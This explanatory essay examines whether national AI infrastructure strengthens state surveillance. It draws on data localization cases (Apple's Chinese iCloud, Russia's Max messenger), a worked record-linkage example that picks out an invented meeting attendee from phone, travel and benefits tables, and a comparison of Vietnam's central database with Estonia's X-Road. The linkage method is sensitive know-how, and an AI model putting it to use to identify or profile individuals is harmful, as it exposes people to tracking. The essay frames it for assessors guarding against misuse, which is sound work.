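# Does national AI infrastructure strengthen domestic surveillance and state control?

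## What national AI infrastructure is, and what has to be compared

National AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, computing clusters, datasets and AI models that are inside a country and that its government owns, funds or directs. The policy behind it, keeping AI data, computing power and models under national control, is usually called "sovereign AI". Governments widely took up the idea after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Chhimpa (2025), in *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy*, puts Canada's programme at up to CAD 2 billion and the United Kingdom's at more than £2 billion.

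A computing cluster that translates government forms can also transcribe intercepted phone calls. Human rights groups therefore ask whether these programmes make it easier for a state to profile, persuade or repress its own residents. Governments mostly answer that they are protecting residents from other actors.

### The four parts

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) splits its subject into data, compute, models and norms. Norms are the values a government wants its systems to follow, and they usually reach developers as rules.

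The term "data" needs the most care because it covers both text that teaches a model a language and records about people. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how Swedish developers trained the GPT-SW3 models partly on Litteraturbanken, a free archive of the country's literature, which is of little use to police. Police could gain more from Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which Singh and Sengupta list among the public infrastructure that supports the country's national AI programme.

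Compute means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that developers need to train and run models. The French government owns the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris and in 2024 put about $44 million into an upgrade that added roughly 1,500 new AI chips. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model on new data. A surveillance system spends most of its operating time on inference.

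Singapore's SEA-LION is a typical national model project, with about $52 million of public money for a family of models that handle 11 Southeast Asian languages. Rules can strengthen or limit state control. Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values, while a binding Canadian directive requires government departments to assess their automated decision systems, report on them publicly and offer recourse.

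Data and computing capacity matter in combination. In Singh and Sengupta's planning model, a country's control over its models depends on what it spends on them directly plus a term θ × D × C. D and C are data and computing capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. The term is zero if either is missing. This is an assumption about AI policy in general, not a measurement of surveillance, but the same logic applies to surveillance. A security service gains little from years of camera footage without chips to analyse it, or from chips without footage.

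### Location, ownership and operational control

Location is where a machine is, ownership is who owns it, and operational control is who runs it from day to day and can log in, change the software or switch it off. These are often split between countries or companies. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is in Europe and is operated only by staff who live in the EU, but the American company owns it through German subsidiaries, as Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues explain in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (2026). S3NS, a French cloud company, is majority-owned by the defence group Thales but uses Google's technology. Even SEA-LION's developers trained its early versions on Amazon's cloud.

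*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. Domestic operators, excluding Chinese firms, accounted for 11% of the value of all projects. The researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%, so the domestic share may be much higher. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024.

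Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, so two governments may have a claim over the same data center. But a government with a good claim may still be unable to compel access. As Richardson and colleagues point out, that depends on its power to enforce the claim and on whether the company cooperates. A data localization law, which requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country, determines where the data is held, but it doesn't resolve competing claims or ensure that a government can compel access.

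### Digital repression and its four uses

Digital repression means using information technology to watch, coerce or manipulate people to deter challenges to the state. This definition follows one that Steven Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave in an interview with the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). Feldstein counts five techniques: surveillance, censorship, disinformation, internet shutdowns and the persecution of individual users. An AI programme is easier to judge if repression is sorted by what the state does to people, which gives four uses.

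- Profiling: gathering and analysing information to sort people or pick them out.
- Censorship: keeping information from them, up to and including a shutdown.
- Persuasion: shaping what they believe, openly or covertly.
- Coercion: threatening or punishing them.

These uses overlap. When pro-government posts bury criticism, a tactic Feldstein calls flooding, persuasion has the same effect as censorship. But the uses depend on different parts of the infrastructure. Profiling needs personal records, censorship and persuasion through AI need a model that people actually use, and coercion needs police officers, which data centres don't provide. A programme can therefore be alarming for one use but irrelevant to another, and a single verdict on "surveillance risk" will usually hide this.

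### The reasons governments give

One stated reason for building national AI infrastructure is to protect data from foreign surveillance. This concern goes back to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on how the agency collected data from American internet companies. Governments and citizens who kept their records with those companies had cause to worry. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) still lists foreign surveillance and foreign legal access to data among the main drivers of AI policy.

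Fear of being cut off has grown since. US export controls delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Tanner and colleagues write that American tariff threats and talk of force over Greenland have unsettled even close allies.

The case for local languages is partly about accuracy. Chavez describes a model from Taiwan's national academy that gave the date of China's National Day, 1 October, when a user asked about National Day. Governments also want domestic AI industries so that their countries are not merely customers of foreign AI, and India has put about $1.14 billion into its national programme. Sellers such as the chip designer Nvidia encourage this ambition. Nvidia's chief executive has been telling governments since 2023 that every country needs its own AI, and sovereign AI reportedly brings the company about $30 billion, or about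 14% of its revenue.

Chavez also noticed that very few governments mention defence or intelligence when they announce computing projects, though he suspects such aims lie in the background. Stated motives are weak evidence either way. A government may sincerely build a cluster to support its national language and still hand it to the interior ministry five years later.

### Three positions

The best-known warning comes from *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025), the annual survey of internet freedom by Freedom House, an American pro-democracy organisation. It argues that models under state oversight may reproduce the state's censorship, that rapid investment may make surveillance such as automated social media monitoring more effective, and that domestic AI may help a government isolate its internet from the rest of the world. It sees these dangers mainly in authoritarian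 states. It also acknowledges the benefits of models that suit local languages, economic gains outside the richest countries, and better protection for sensitive data. *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, a later Just Security article by the same writers, says the concerns may arise in democracies too, but are most acute where civil society can hardly hold the government to account.

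The argument about walling off is that national AI could make it easier for a state to cut its country off from the global internet. Iran announced a national AI platform in March 2025, and a senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost all outside connection. If so, the platform removes one reason to avoid a shutdown. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026), the next edition of the Freedom House survey, reports that Iran cut most of its population off for about 88 days in 2026. In that account, the authorities relied on network controls, satellite jamming and expensive access packages for a few people, and AI played no visible part.

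The headline numbers in Freedom House's survey don't measure the effect of AI either, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. In the 2025 edition, conditions worsened in 27 of 72 countries and improved in 17. In October 2026, Vesteinsson reported a sixteenth straight year of decline, with 16 of 38 countries worse and 8 better. Freedom House had paused its coverage of the other 34. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that after losing US government funding, Freedom House relied on staff-written summaries and consulted independent experts on only some countries, so the two years are not directly comparable. Shutdowns and arrests account for much of the worst decline. The closest case to a test of state-owned infrastructure is Kyrgyzstan, which in July 2025 nationalised a telecommunications company and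 ordered every provider to route international traffic through it. This made it easy for the authorities to monitor and censor that traffic without AI.

On the second view, domestic control protects people from foreign powers and foreign firms. Brazil's government presents its $4 billion AI plan as a way to give Brazilians and their institutions more say over the technology, and the European Union's talk of "digital sovereignty" rests on a similar idea. Tanner and colleagues state the argument well without fully endorsing it: a handful of companies and countries now make decisions that affect everyone, the people affected cannot vote them out, and national programmes can bring some of those decisions back under democratic control. They add that the same programmes could speed the loss of rights in countries that lack democratic and transparent norms.

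This second view leaves out the power of arrest. A foreign agency may read a resident's messages, but it can rarely arrest her, whereas her own government can. *The sovereignty trap*, a 2024 essay from DFRLab, a research group that studies digital threats to democracy, points out that "sovereignty" can mean taking power back from American technology companies, but can also mean that the state alone defines, guarantees or denies rights. A server abroad may well be safer for a dissident under an authoritarian government, while a domestic one may be safer for someone who can sue her own government but has no standing against a foreign one.

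The third position is that courts and other institutions matter more than where the servers are. Feldstein told USIP that domestic factors, such as leaders' incentives and the capacity of the security forces, explain the adoption of repressive tools better than foreign supply does. In an opinion piece, Chhimpa, a student researcher, applies this point to democracies, arguing that national AI clouds concentrate opaque power wherever outsiders cannot audit them. He writes that countries are connecting biometric databases to these clouds for predictive policing, but does not name any of them.

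Bangladesh offers better evidence. After an uprising removed Sheikh Hasina's government in August 2024, the country recorded the survey's largest improvement two years running and went a full year without an internet shutdown for the first time since 2016. The government changed far more than the infrastructure did. Yet the interim authorities sometimes used the previous government's methods against supporters of the former ruling party, and more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges as of May 2026. This is a reason for caution even when a government with powerful tools behaves well.

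Feldstein also thinks technology matters. He expects digital tools to transform the tracking of opponents in states with capable security agencies, such as China and Russia, but to do much less in Bangladesh or Uganda, where the forces lack discipline and trained analysts. This is close to what Freedom House says about authoritarian states. It is still disputed whether the data centre adds anything to an assessment that already accounts for the kind of government and police a country has.

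### What the infrastructure adds

The question is therefore what a state can do with national AI infrastructure that it could not do with the tools it already has. Nearly every government has police files, many rent foreign clouds, and some buy spyware or commercial data about their residents. The Philippines under President Rodrigo Duterte shows why the comparison matters. Chinese companies were helping to install surveillance cameras in Manila, but Feldstein considers the cameras a side activity. Repression relied mainly on disinformation and harassment on Facebook.

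Freedom House documents many other states that repressed people with what they had. The right-hand column below gives possibilities to check, not findings.

| Use | What a state did without a national AI programme | What such a programme could add |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Serbia's authorities searched the phones of journalists and activists with tools from the firm Cellebrite | Analysis of whole populations instead of one phone at a time |
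| Censorship | Egypt restricted access to some 600 proxy servers, news outlets and other sites over three years | A chatbot that leaves a subject out, with no blocked page to notice |
| Persuasion | A bot network in Ghana posted messages written with ChatGPT in support of the ruling party | The same messages from a model with no foreign company watching |
| Coercion | Kenya's police arrested hundreds of protesters | Faster selection of whom to arrest, if the police can act on it |

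The Ghanaian case became public because OpenAI disclosed it. A ministry that runs its own model has no such supplier monitoring its use, so the comparison has to cover cost and permission as well as ability. National infrastructure might weaken the check provided by supplier refusal, meaning a technology company's ability to deny, limit or withdraw a service because of how a government uses it. The effect might be small. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes partner governments configuring their systems while the underlying advanced chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure stay American in origin or control.

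The difference can also come out in residents' favour, if a programme moves their records from a foreign company with weak duties to a domestic body that a court can inspect. An assessor has to establish which case applies, and can do so by asking seven questions in this order:

1. Who can reach the data, in law and in practice?
2. Are databases joined, so that entries about one person match up, and who runs them?
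3. How much surveillance does the compute allow?
4. What does the national model suppress or promote?
5. Does the added capacity lead to more control over people?
6. Can suppliers refuse?
7. Can a body outside the agency's chain of command stop misuse?

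## Establishing who can reach localized data

Data localization affects surveillance mainly by changing whom the police have to ask. To get records stored abroad, a domestic agency has to go through a foreign company and often a foreign judge. A local order may be enough if the records are stored in the country, although what the police can read still depends on who holds the encryption keys.

### Asking abroad

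Police outside the United States who want emails from an American company usually have to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. They send the request to their own justice ministry or a similar office, which forwards it to the US Department of Justice. American prosecutors then ask a judge for a search warrant, and the judge has to find probable cause. The process often takes months. The request can also fail, since an American judge is unlikely to approve a search for evidence that someone insulted a president.

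Apple applies this rule to foreign police who want the content of an account, such as photos and messages, except in emergencies. It also accepts a faster route under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that allows approved governments to send orders directly to American companies. Britain has such an agreement, and in the second half of 2025 Apple received between 2,000 and 2,499 British requests for content under it. An approved government can therefore request content in volume without requiring companies to store it locally, so localization would add less to its powers.

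Apple often gives foreign police account details, such as names and connection records, in response to an ordinary local request, without a treaty request. In the second half of 2017, the last full reporting period before it handed over its Chinese users' data, Apple provided such details for 31 of 35 Chinese account requests and content for none, according to its *Report on Government and Private Party Requests for Customer Information*.

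### What changes inside the border

Some localization laws make companies store certain data on local servers. Others restrict transfers abroad, or allow them only with the user's consent, an official permit or a privacy assessment, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Data localization*. Even a law that only requires a local copy gives domestic agencies a copy they can demand.

Once a local operator holds the data, a domestic court or agency can order disclosure under domestic law alone. A country may require a judge to approve each order or let a ministry approve its own, and some governments, such as India's, can exempt agencies from data protection law. Localization also makes disclosure orders much easier to enforce, because the company now has equipment and staff within reach of the police.

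Whoever runs a data center can copy its disks, but a copy of well-encrypted data is useless without the keys. When Apple announced that it would move data to China, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Apple in China* (Cryptography Engineering, 2018) who would hold the keys, because the location of the files did not determine how secure they were.

| Who holds the keys | What domestic police need in order to read the content |
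|---|---|
| The user, on their own device | The device, the user's cooperation or a flaw in the app |
| A foreign company, outside the country | The company's cooperation, usually after a treaty request |
| A foreign company, on machines inside the country | Pressure on its local partner or staff, or a way into the machines |
| A domestic operator | An order to the operator |
| The agency itself | Nothing further |

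Some states also require permanent interception equipment on a provider's network. When police send a written order, someone at the company reads it, and the company can object to it and record it. A permanent connection may let an agency take data directly, in which case the company may not know whose data the agency took and can't include the access in a transparency report.

A company with local staff may also give in to a government demand it has the legal right to refuse, because its employees could go to prison. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition voting app from their stores after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute local employees. That case involved censorship rather than disclosure, but the same threat could make an engineer with a password hand over data.

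### Apple's iCloud in China

iCloud is Apple's online storage service for backups, photos and documents, and Apple holds the keys to most of what is in it. Fortune (2014) reported that Apple had begun storing Chinese users' data on servers belonging to China Telecom, a state-owned phone company. Apple said it encrypted everything and that China Telecom could not read the content.

In November 2016 China approved a law requiring companies to keep personal information collected in China inside the country. According to a 2021 New York Times investigation, republished by Business Standard, Apple wanted to keep the encryption keys to its Chinese customers' iCloud data in the United States, while Chinese officials wanted them in China. The initial agreement deliberately left the keys' location vague. Eight months later the keys were on their way to China, and the reporters could not establish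 why.

On 28 February 2018, Apple transferred its mainland iCloud service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The encryption keys moved to China too, MacRumors (2018) reported, and Apple said it had argued against the rule and lost. That July, GCBD moved the data to China Telecom's cloud business, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Chinese iCloud Data Moved to Servers Managed by State-Owned Mobile Operator* (2018). China Telecom had also stored Apple's encrypted files in 2014, but by 2018 the keys were in China and a state company was the service's legal operator.

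The Times reporters drew on internal Apple documents and interviews with 17 current and former employees. According to the Bangkok Post's version of the story, state employees physically manage the computers, and the encryption keys are kept in the same data centres as the data they protect. New terms of service stated that both Apple and GCBD would have access to everything customers stored. Apple normally keeps such keys in tamper-resistant devices made by Thales, but China would not approve them, so Apple built its own. Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position* quotes Green as suggesting that China may not have trusted Western hardware to be secure, may have found it too hard to get into, or both.

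The change in the data's legal owner may matter as much as control of the encryption keys. According to the Times, American law has long barred American companies from giving customers' data to Chinese police. The police now ask GCBD for the data instead of Apple, which in effect bypasses the treaty process. A person who helped create this arrangement said Apple believes it shields the company from American law.

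Apple says that it still controls the keys, that its encryption in China is more advanced than elsewhere and that it has never compromised users' security. Security experts and Apple engineers told the Times that the company would find it nearly impossible to stop the Chinese government from accessing the data. But the reporters found nothing in the documents to show that the government had accessed it.

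Apple's counts of Chinese account requests are the best evidence of what happened next. The figures below come from its reports for the second half of 2017, the first half of 2023, and the second halves of 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Requests | Accounts named | Requests for which Apple provided content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2017 | 35 | 585 | 0 |
| January–June 2023 | 104 | 636 | 8 (8%) |
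| July–December 2024 | 468 | 2,711 | 103 (22%) |
| July–December 2025 | 441 | 2,461 | 293 (66%) |

Content disclosure rose steeply only after early 2023, at least five years after the keys moved. By 2021, Apple said it had provided iCloud contents in nine cases since the handover, according to AppleInsider's *Report details security compromises Apple has made to placate China*. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the number of requests fell slightly while the number that yielded content nearly tripled, so more requests can't explain that increase. Police may have begun asking for different things, or Apple and GCBD may have changed how they respond. The tables do not separate fraud cases from political ones.

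The number of accounts whose data Apple hands over is a poor measure of repression. TechNode (2020) reported that Apple gave more account data to China than to any other country in the first half of 2019. However, Apple had attributed an earlier spike in Chinese accounts mainly to a fraud investigation, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Updated Transparency Report Webpage*. The counts may also be too low, because Apple reports only the requests it receives. Chinese police send theirs to GCBD, and anyone who can take data directly from the machines does not need to request it.

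The delay is the worrying part for an assessor, because someone who examined the arrangement in 2021 would have found nine cases and might reasonably have called the fears exaggerated.

### Russia's localization law and its successors

Russia adopted its localization law in July 2014. Since September 2015, the law has required companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside Russia. For *The Human Rights Costs of Data Localization Around the World*, Funk and Brody interviewed Alena Epifanova, who places the law in the context of the Snowden leaks and the annexation of Crimea.

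Many foreign firms did not comply. Russia blocked the professional network LinkedIn in November 2016. In 2019 it raised the maximum fine to 6 million roubles for a first offence and 18 million roubles (less than $300,000 at the time) for a repeat offence. Losing the Russian market is a much greater threat to a large technology company than a fine it can easily afford.

Russian laws passed in 2016 require telecom operators to keep the contents of calls and messages for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for three years. Messaging services must give the Federal Security Service (FSB) whatever it needs to decode users' messages. Telegram refused, and Russia tried to block it for two years from April 2018, with little success.

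The FSB gets its access largely through SORM, Russia's long-standing interception system. DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) explains that providers connect their networks to SORM and the FSB works through locally installed control systems. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian agencies had direct access to mobile phone networks. The agencies needed a judge's authorization but did not have to show it to the operator, so the operator could not check whether they had it.

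SORM and the retention laws work only on companies the state can compel to comply. In the second half of 2017, Russian agencies sent Apple 405 requests about devices, mostly lost or stolen phones, and received data for 350. In the second half of 2025, they sent two and received no data. Apple also rejected the only Russian account request from that period. A localization law does little to help the police if foreign companies won't obey it and residents keep using their services.

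Russia has dealt with this by replacing the foreign companies. It banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022 and blocked YouTube and WhatsApp in February 2026, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026). Russia.Post reports that the authorities typically offer a domestic alternative before they restrict a foreign service. For messaging, the alternative is Max, an app from the state-controlled company VK that also gives access to public services. Since September 2025, every new phone sold in Russia has been required to have Max installed. Property managers must use it to contact tenants, and the authorities have told banks to stop messaging clients on Telegram and WhatsApp.

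The pressure seems to be slowly working. Max reached 68 million people a day in April 2026, passing Telegram, at 50 million, for the first time, according to audience figures in Meduza's *You already know Russia’s Max messenger spies on users* (2026). Telegram still had a slightly larger monthly reach. DFRLab also relays a journalist's report that some Russian officials distrust Max enough to buy separate phones for it.

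The most detailed technical study is InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026). Max is hard to inspect because it uses its own protocol and Russian state cryptography from a vendor that the FSB licenses, and it shuts down when it detects analysis tools. InterSecLab, a digital security lab, spent nine weeks reading the app's traffic from the inside. It found that VK can change what Max does for a single user without that user noticing. VK can switch on functions including VPN detection (VPNs are tools for getting around blocks), scanning of the user's network and transcription of voice messages, according to The Moscow Times' *VK может удаленно включать слежку за пользователями Max* (2026). Max has no end-to-end encryption, which would leave the keys only with the people in a conversation, so its operator can technically read messages.

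AI has a small and disputed part in this. In May 2026, a programmer who took the Max app apart reported finding a neural network that could transcribe calls, spot keywords and recognise a speaker's voice, and said VK had removed it from a version released a few days earlier. Max's press office called the findings fake. Its representatives had earlier said that machine learning in calls only adjusts connection quality.

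Max has continued to expand its data collection and its links to other systems. In September 2026 VK changed Max's privacy policy to cover which channels users view and how they react to them, according to The Moscow Times' *«Передает данные ФСБ». Госмессенджер Max начал следить за лайками и комментариями россиян* (2026). CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» подключат к госсистеме, контролирующей сотовые номера и мобильных операторов* (2026) reported in November that Max would connect to a state system that checks the SIM cards behind its accounts.

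DFRLab calls the data stored by Max "likely accessible" to the FSB. Max's privacy policy allows VK to share data with state agencies, Russian law obliges VK to cooperate, and Max has no end-to-end encryption to prevent it, so there seems to be little to stop the FSB from getting the data. But this evidence doesn't prove that the FSB has read a particular person's messages, because watching the traffic on a phone can't reveal what VK does on its own servers.

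### The evidence across countries

No published cross-national study appears to isolate the effect of localization laws on surveillance or arrests. The evidence consists of case studies and correlations. Freedom House argues in a special report that localization gives officials access to a massive dataset, including location records that could identify people at a peaceful protest. This account of the mechanism is sound, but it does not show how often officials use that access.

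The effect of data localization laws is hard to measure. Governments often pass them while tightening control in other ways, as Russia did, so a rise in arrests afterwards might have happened anyway. A convincing study would compare countries that adopted a law with similar ones that did not, before and after the change. It would also need to measure what data agencies obtained, but there are no public figures on secret interception.

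Apple's tables allow a rough version of this comparison. Account requests from China rose almost thirteenfold between late 2017 and late 2025, but account requests from all countries rose almost tenfold, so most of that growth probably had little to do with localization. But the number of requests from China for which Apple provided content rose from 0 in the second half of 2017 to 293 in the second half of 2025, while the combined number for all other countries except the United States and Brazil rose from 1 to 37.

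Apple's disclosures of content also rose in Brazil, which has no general localization law and where no state company runs iCloud. Apple provided content for 108 requests there in the second half of 2017 and 1,942 in the second half of 2025. A country can apparently get content regularly from a foreign company by other legal means. Apple also challenged Chinese requests about as rarely as British ones in late 2025 (3 of 441, compared with 19 of 3,296). The figures fit the view that the Guizhou arrangement opened a route to content that most foreign police lack, but they can't show that localization alone caused the rise in China.

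### Three objections

Data localization helps a government much more when it is trying to find dissidents it has never heard of than when it wants to follow forty known ones. An agency with a standing connection to a domestic operator can look at one more person with almost no extra effort, whereas hacking takes effort for each target and data brokers rarely have private messages to sell. Localization adds little when the police already know whom they want, as in Serbia's searches of journalists' phones, because they can hack those phones. It also adds little for location or shopping records in countries where brokers sell them freely.

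A second objection is that end-to-end encryption or user-held keys leave little to seize. This is true of message content as long as the app works as claimed and people are free to use it, but the provider may still know who contacted whom and when. A government can also block encrypted apps. InterSecLab dates Russia's block on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messenger, to August 2024, and a block on WhatsApp followed.

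Encryption also protects data less when AI processes it, because a model generally needs readable data. A ministry that sends health records to a national cloud for analysis has to let the cloud's machines decrypt them. Some hardware can shield data from the cloud's operator during processing, but an assessor would have to find out who controls that hardware and its keys.

European governments, by contrast, want data stored locally to keep it away from American authorities. The CLOUD Act obliges American providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" even when it is stored abroad. The broader worry about American access has some basis, since Apple received American foreign intelligence orders for content covering between 77,500 and 77,999 accounts in the second half of 2025. Apple says it has never received an order for bulk data.

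Storing data in Europe does not by itself keep it from American authorities. They could still argue that Amazon, as the parent company, controls the data in its European Sovereign Cloud. S3NS relies on Google but is better placed because its majority owner is French. The case that data is protected is strongest when a European company runs the service, or when the customer keeps the encryption keys and the provider can hand over only encrypted files. Even then, the protection is against American authorities. A French agency can still serve a French order on a French operator, and residents are better off only if French courts restrain the agency.

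### What to ask for

An assessor can check most of this on paper. A government with nothing to hide should be able to produce these documents, perhaps with technical details removed:

- The localization law, its exemptions and the rules on who can order disclosure. An agency that can sign its own orders is a bad sign.
- The operator's ownership records, its contract with any foreign partner and the terms that users accept. Look for a change of legal owner that takes requests out of a foreign court's reach.
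- The key management plan, including where the keys are, who can use them and whether the operator could decrypt data without the foreign partner. Keys in the same state-run building as the data deserve hard questions.
- The licence conditions on interception equipment. The provider should see an authorization for every interception and keep its own log.
- Disclosure counts for several years, with content separate from account details and refusals listed. A rising share of requests that yield content matters more than the total.
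- A list of everyone with administrator access, who employs them and what protects them if they refuse an order.
- For a state-backed app, an independent technical test. Remote settings for individual users are a serious warning, especially if the government is blocking encrypted rivals at the same time.

Counts of the government requests for which a company hands over content need to be checked every year, because they can stay low for years after the encryption keys move. Apple moved the keys for Chinese users' iCloud data to China in 2018, and in the first half of 2023 it still reported providing content for only eight requests there.

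## Checking whether databases are joined and who runs them

Police with access to a database still need to know whose record to open. If the database is joined to others, they can search by place or habit and get the names of people they had never heard of.

### How four ordinary tables name a person

Record linkage means matching entries about the same person across separate databases, usually through a shared identity number. Suppose critics of a mayor met in a hall one Saturday from 18:00 to 20:00 and kept no attendance list. The city can draw on four tables, each kept for a routine purpose. The people and entries are invented.

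| Table | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity register | Lives across the city, phone ending 142 | Lives beside the hall, phone ending 377 | Lives across the city, phone ending 905 |
| Phone records | Near the hall 17:50–20:10 | Near the hall all day | Near the hall 17:50–20:10 |
| Travel cards | Tram in at 17:45, out at 20:15 | No trips | Tram in at 17:45, out at 20:15 |
| Benefits | Jobseeker, no employer | Pension | Wage top-up, works at the bakery beside the hall |

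The phone records contain only numbers, so an analyst needs the identity register to find out whose they are. All three phones were near the hall, but Ben lives there and Cleo works there. Ana does neither, and she arrived around the time the meeting started and left around the time it ended. A police officer would start with her. The officer could easily be wrong, since Ana may have been visiting her mother and Ben may have attended the meeting.

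If every table includes the same ID number for each person, as India's Aadhaar number could allow, matching records is trivial. Without one, an analyst has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, all of which contain errors. The standard method comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's 1969 paper *A Theory for Record Linkage*. For each field that agrees, the analyst divides m, the chance of agreement if both records belong to one person, by u, the chance if they belong to different people. The analyst then multiplies these ratios to find how much the evidence raises the odds of a match.

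If full birth dates agree in 95% of true matches and in 1 of 25,000 false ones, a matching birth date multiplies the odds that two entries belong to the same person by 23,750. A matching surname that 1% of residents share multiplies them by 95. Together they raise the odds about 2.26 million times. In a city of a million people, where the odds start at about one in a million, the result is roughly 2.3 to 1. A matching postcode with a ratio of 90 lifts this to about 200 to 1. This calculation assumes that the fields are independent, which is not quite true because relatives share surnames and postcodes. Still, three common fields can often link records without an identity number, though with more mistakes than an identity number would produce.

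### Central stores and federated systems

Governments join databases in two main ways. They can copy everything into one central store, or build a federated system, in which each agency keeps its own data and answers the others' queries through a shared exchange that logs each request.

Sixteen databases can be paired in 120 ways. In a federated system, someone normally has to approve each new connection, and the agency that owns the data can refuse. In a central store, 16 uploads make all 120 pairs available to anyone with broad access. Central stores also make searching by pattern much easier. A typical federated query retrieves the address of one named person, whereas finding Ana requires a search for everyone who fits a description.

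This difference does not always hold. An agency that can send unlimited queries and keep the answers can build its own central store, and the operator of a central store can limit users to single lookups. An assessor therefore needs to know both where the data is and which queries the system permits.

Vietnam has chosen a central store and Estonia a federated system.

| | Vietnam | Estonia |
|---|---|---|
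| Operator | Police ministry | Each agency runs its own database |
| Who can add data or uses | The prime minister, for agencies' internal data | Parliament in principle, though agencies have gone ahead without it |
| Can residents see who looked? | Agencies decide what change logs to keep | Yes, for 22 databases |
| Publicly documented misuse | None found | About 2,000 bank statements, among other cases |

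The last row is a poor guide to which system is more dangerous. In Estonia, an ombudsman inspects databases, and reporters publish what she finds.

### Vietnam's National Data Center

Vietnam opened National Data Center No. 1 in Hanoi on 18 August 2025 under the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. VietNamNet reported that by December the centre had combined 157 million records from 16 databases. Vietnam has about 100 million people, so if every database had a record on each of them, the total would be about ten times as large. Some of the databases may cover things other than people, but the merger was evidently at an early stage. To Lam, the Communist Party leader and a former minister of public security, said during a visit that only the "shell" was essentially built and that the data and its uses were underdeveloped. Vietnam News' *Better data integration key to improving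 public administration efficiency* (2026) cites research by Viettel, a telecoms company owned by the military, which found that public data systems were still fragmented in July 2026.

A major general directs Vietnam's National Data Center. According to the Ministry of Public Security's *National Data Center requested to master core technologies* (2026), the centre plans to build Vietnamese-language and sector-specific datasets as a foundation for training Vietnamese AI models. The ministry does not state whether these datasets will include personal records. Thanh Luan's *National Data Center rolls out work plan for 2026* (2025) reports that the centre also advises the ministry's leaders and developed the portal through which residents apply for public services. Vietnam News' *Việt Nam to strengthen data governance for development and competitiveness* (2026) names the ministry as the drafter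 of a new data security law.

The centre's legal basis is the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Data, No. 60/2024/QH15* (2024). Article 30 requires national databases to use the centre's infrastructure. In this English translation, Article 14 also requires them to store their data there, but in another, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Data* (2024), it only permits this. Anyone assessing the centre would therefore need a Vietnamese lawyer to read the original.

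Four other provisions matter more for surveillance:

- Article 18 obliges organisations and individuals to hand data to the state, without the consent of the people it describes, when there is a threat to national security that falls short of an emergency. Riots, terrorism and disasters also qualify.
- Article 22 lets state agencies decrypt data without the owner's consent in the same situations.
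- Article 34 lets the prime minister add agencies' internal data to the combined database for a list of purposes that ends with "national interests and public interests".
- Article 35 includes fighting crime among the database's uses and opens it to Communist Party agencies as well as state ones, within their functions.

The law has safeguards too. Agencies that receive data under Article 18 must use it for proper purposes, destroy it when they no longer need it and notify the people it describes. Connecting another information system to the combined database requires the data's owner to agree in writing, but that agreement is with the Ministry of Public Security. Article 26 leaves decisions about keeping logs of how data is combined, copied, transferred and deleted to state agencies, and its list of logged actions omits viewing a record.

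The documented uses are administrative. The centre has helped restructure 82 government procedures and is taking over the public services portal. The fear is that the police will use the combined records to find and punish government critics. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments, reports that critics warn of overreach, given the government's history of interpreting categories such as national security broadly. There appears to be no public case in which the combined database led police to a dissident. The ministry's cyber police handled 19 major cases in the first half of 2026, and prosecutors charged more than 200 suspects in 17 of them, but Vietnam News' *Inside Việt Nam’s National Cybersecurity Centre* mentions no role for the data centre. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the organisation that runs the system is also the one that would know of any misuse.

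The joined data is still expanding. A draft law on electronic identification would link online transaction accounts to national electronic identities in high-risk sectors, so private companies' records would also contain the shared key. The minister, General Lương Tam Quang, promised that collecting data would require consent and that the synchronised data would exclude the contents of transactions, according to Vietnam News' *Electronic identification must go hand in hand with privacy protection*. The ministry is also working on a government resolution for a traffic data centre, according to Vietnam News' *Gov’t to accelerate traffic data centre and management system* (2026). If the resolution covers records of individual vehicles, the centre would hold something like the travel table in the example above.

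### Estonia's X-Road and its disputes

Estonia is evidence against the claim that linked databases lead to repression. Vesteinsson rates it the freest online environment in the 2026 survey, yet its agencies have exchanged data through X-Road since 2001, and every resident has a personal code that links their records across databases. When a tax official needs an address, her agency's server sends a signed and encrypted request to the population register's server. The register's server checks that the agency may use that service, then answers, and both servers log the exchange. A central component lists the members, but the data does not pass through it.

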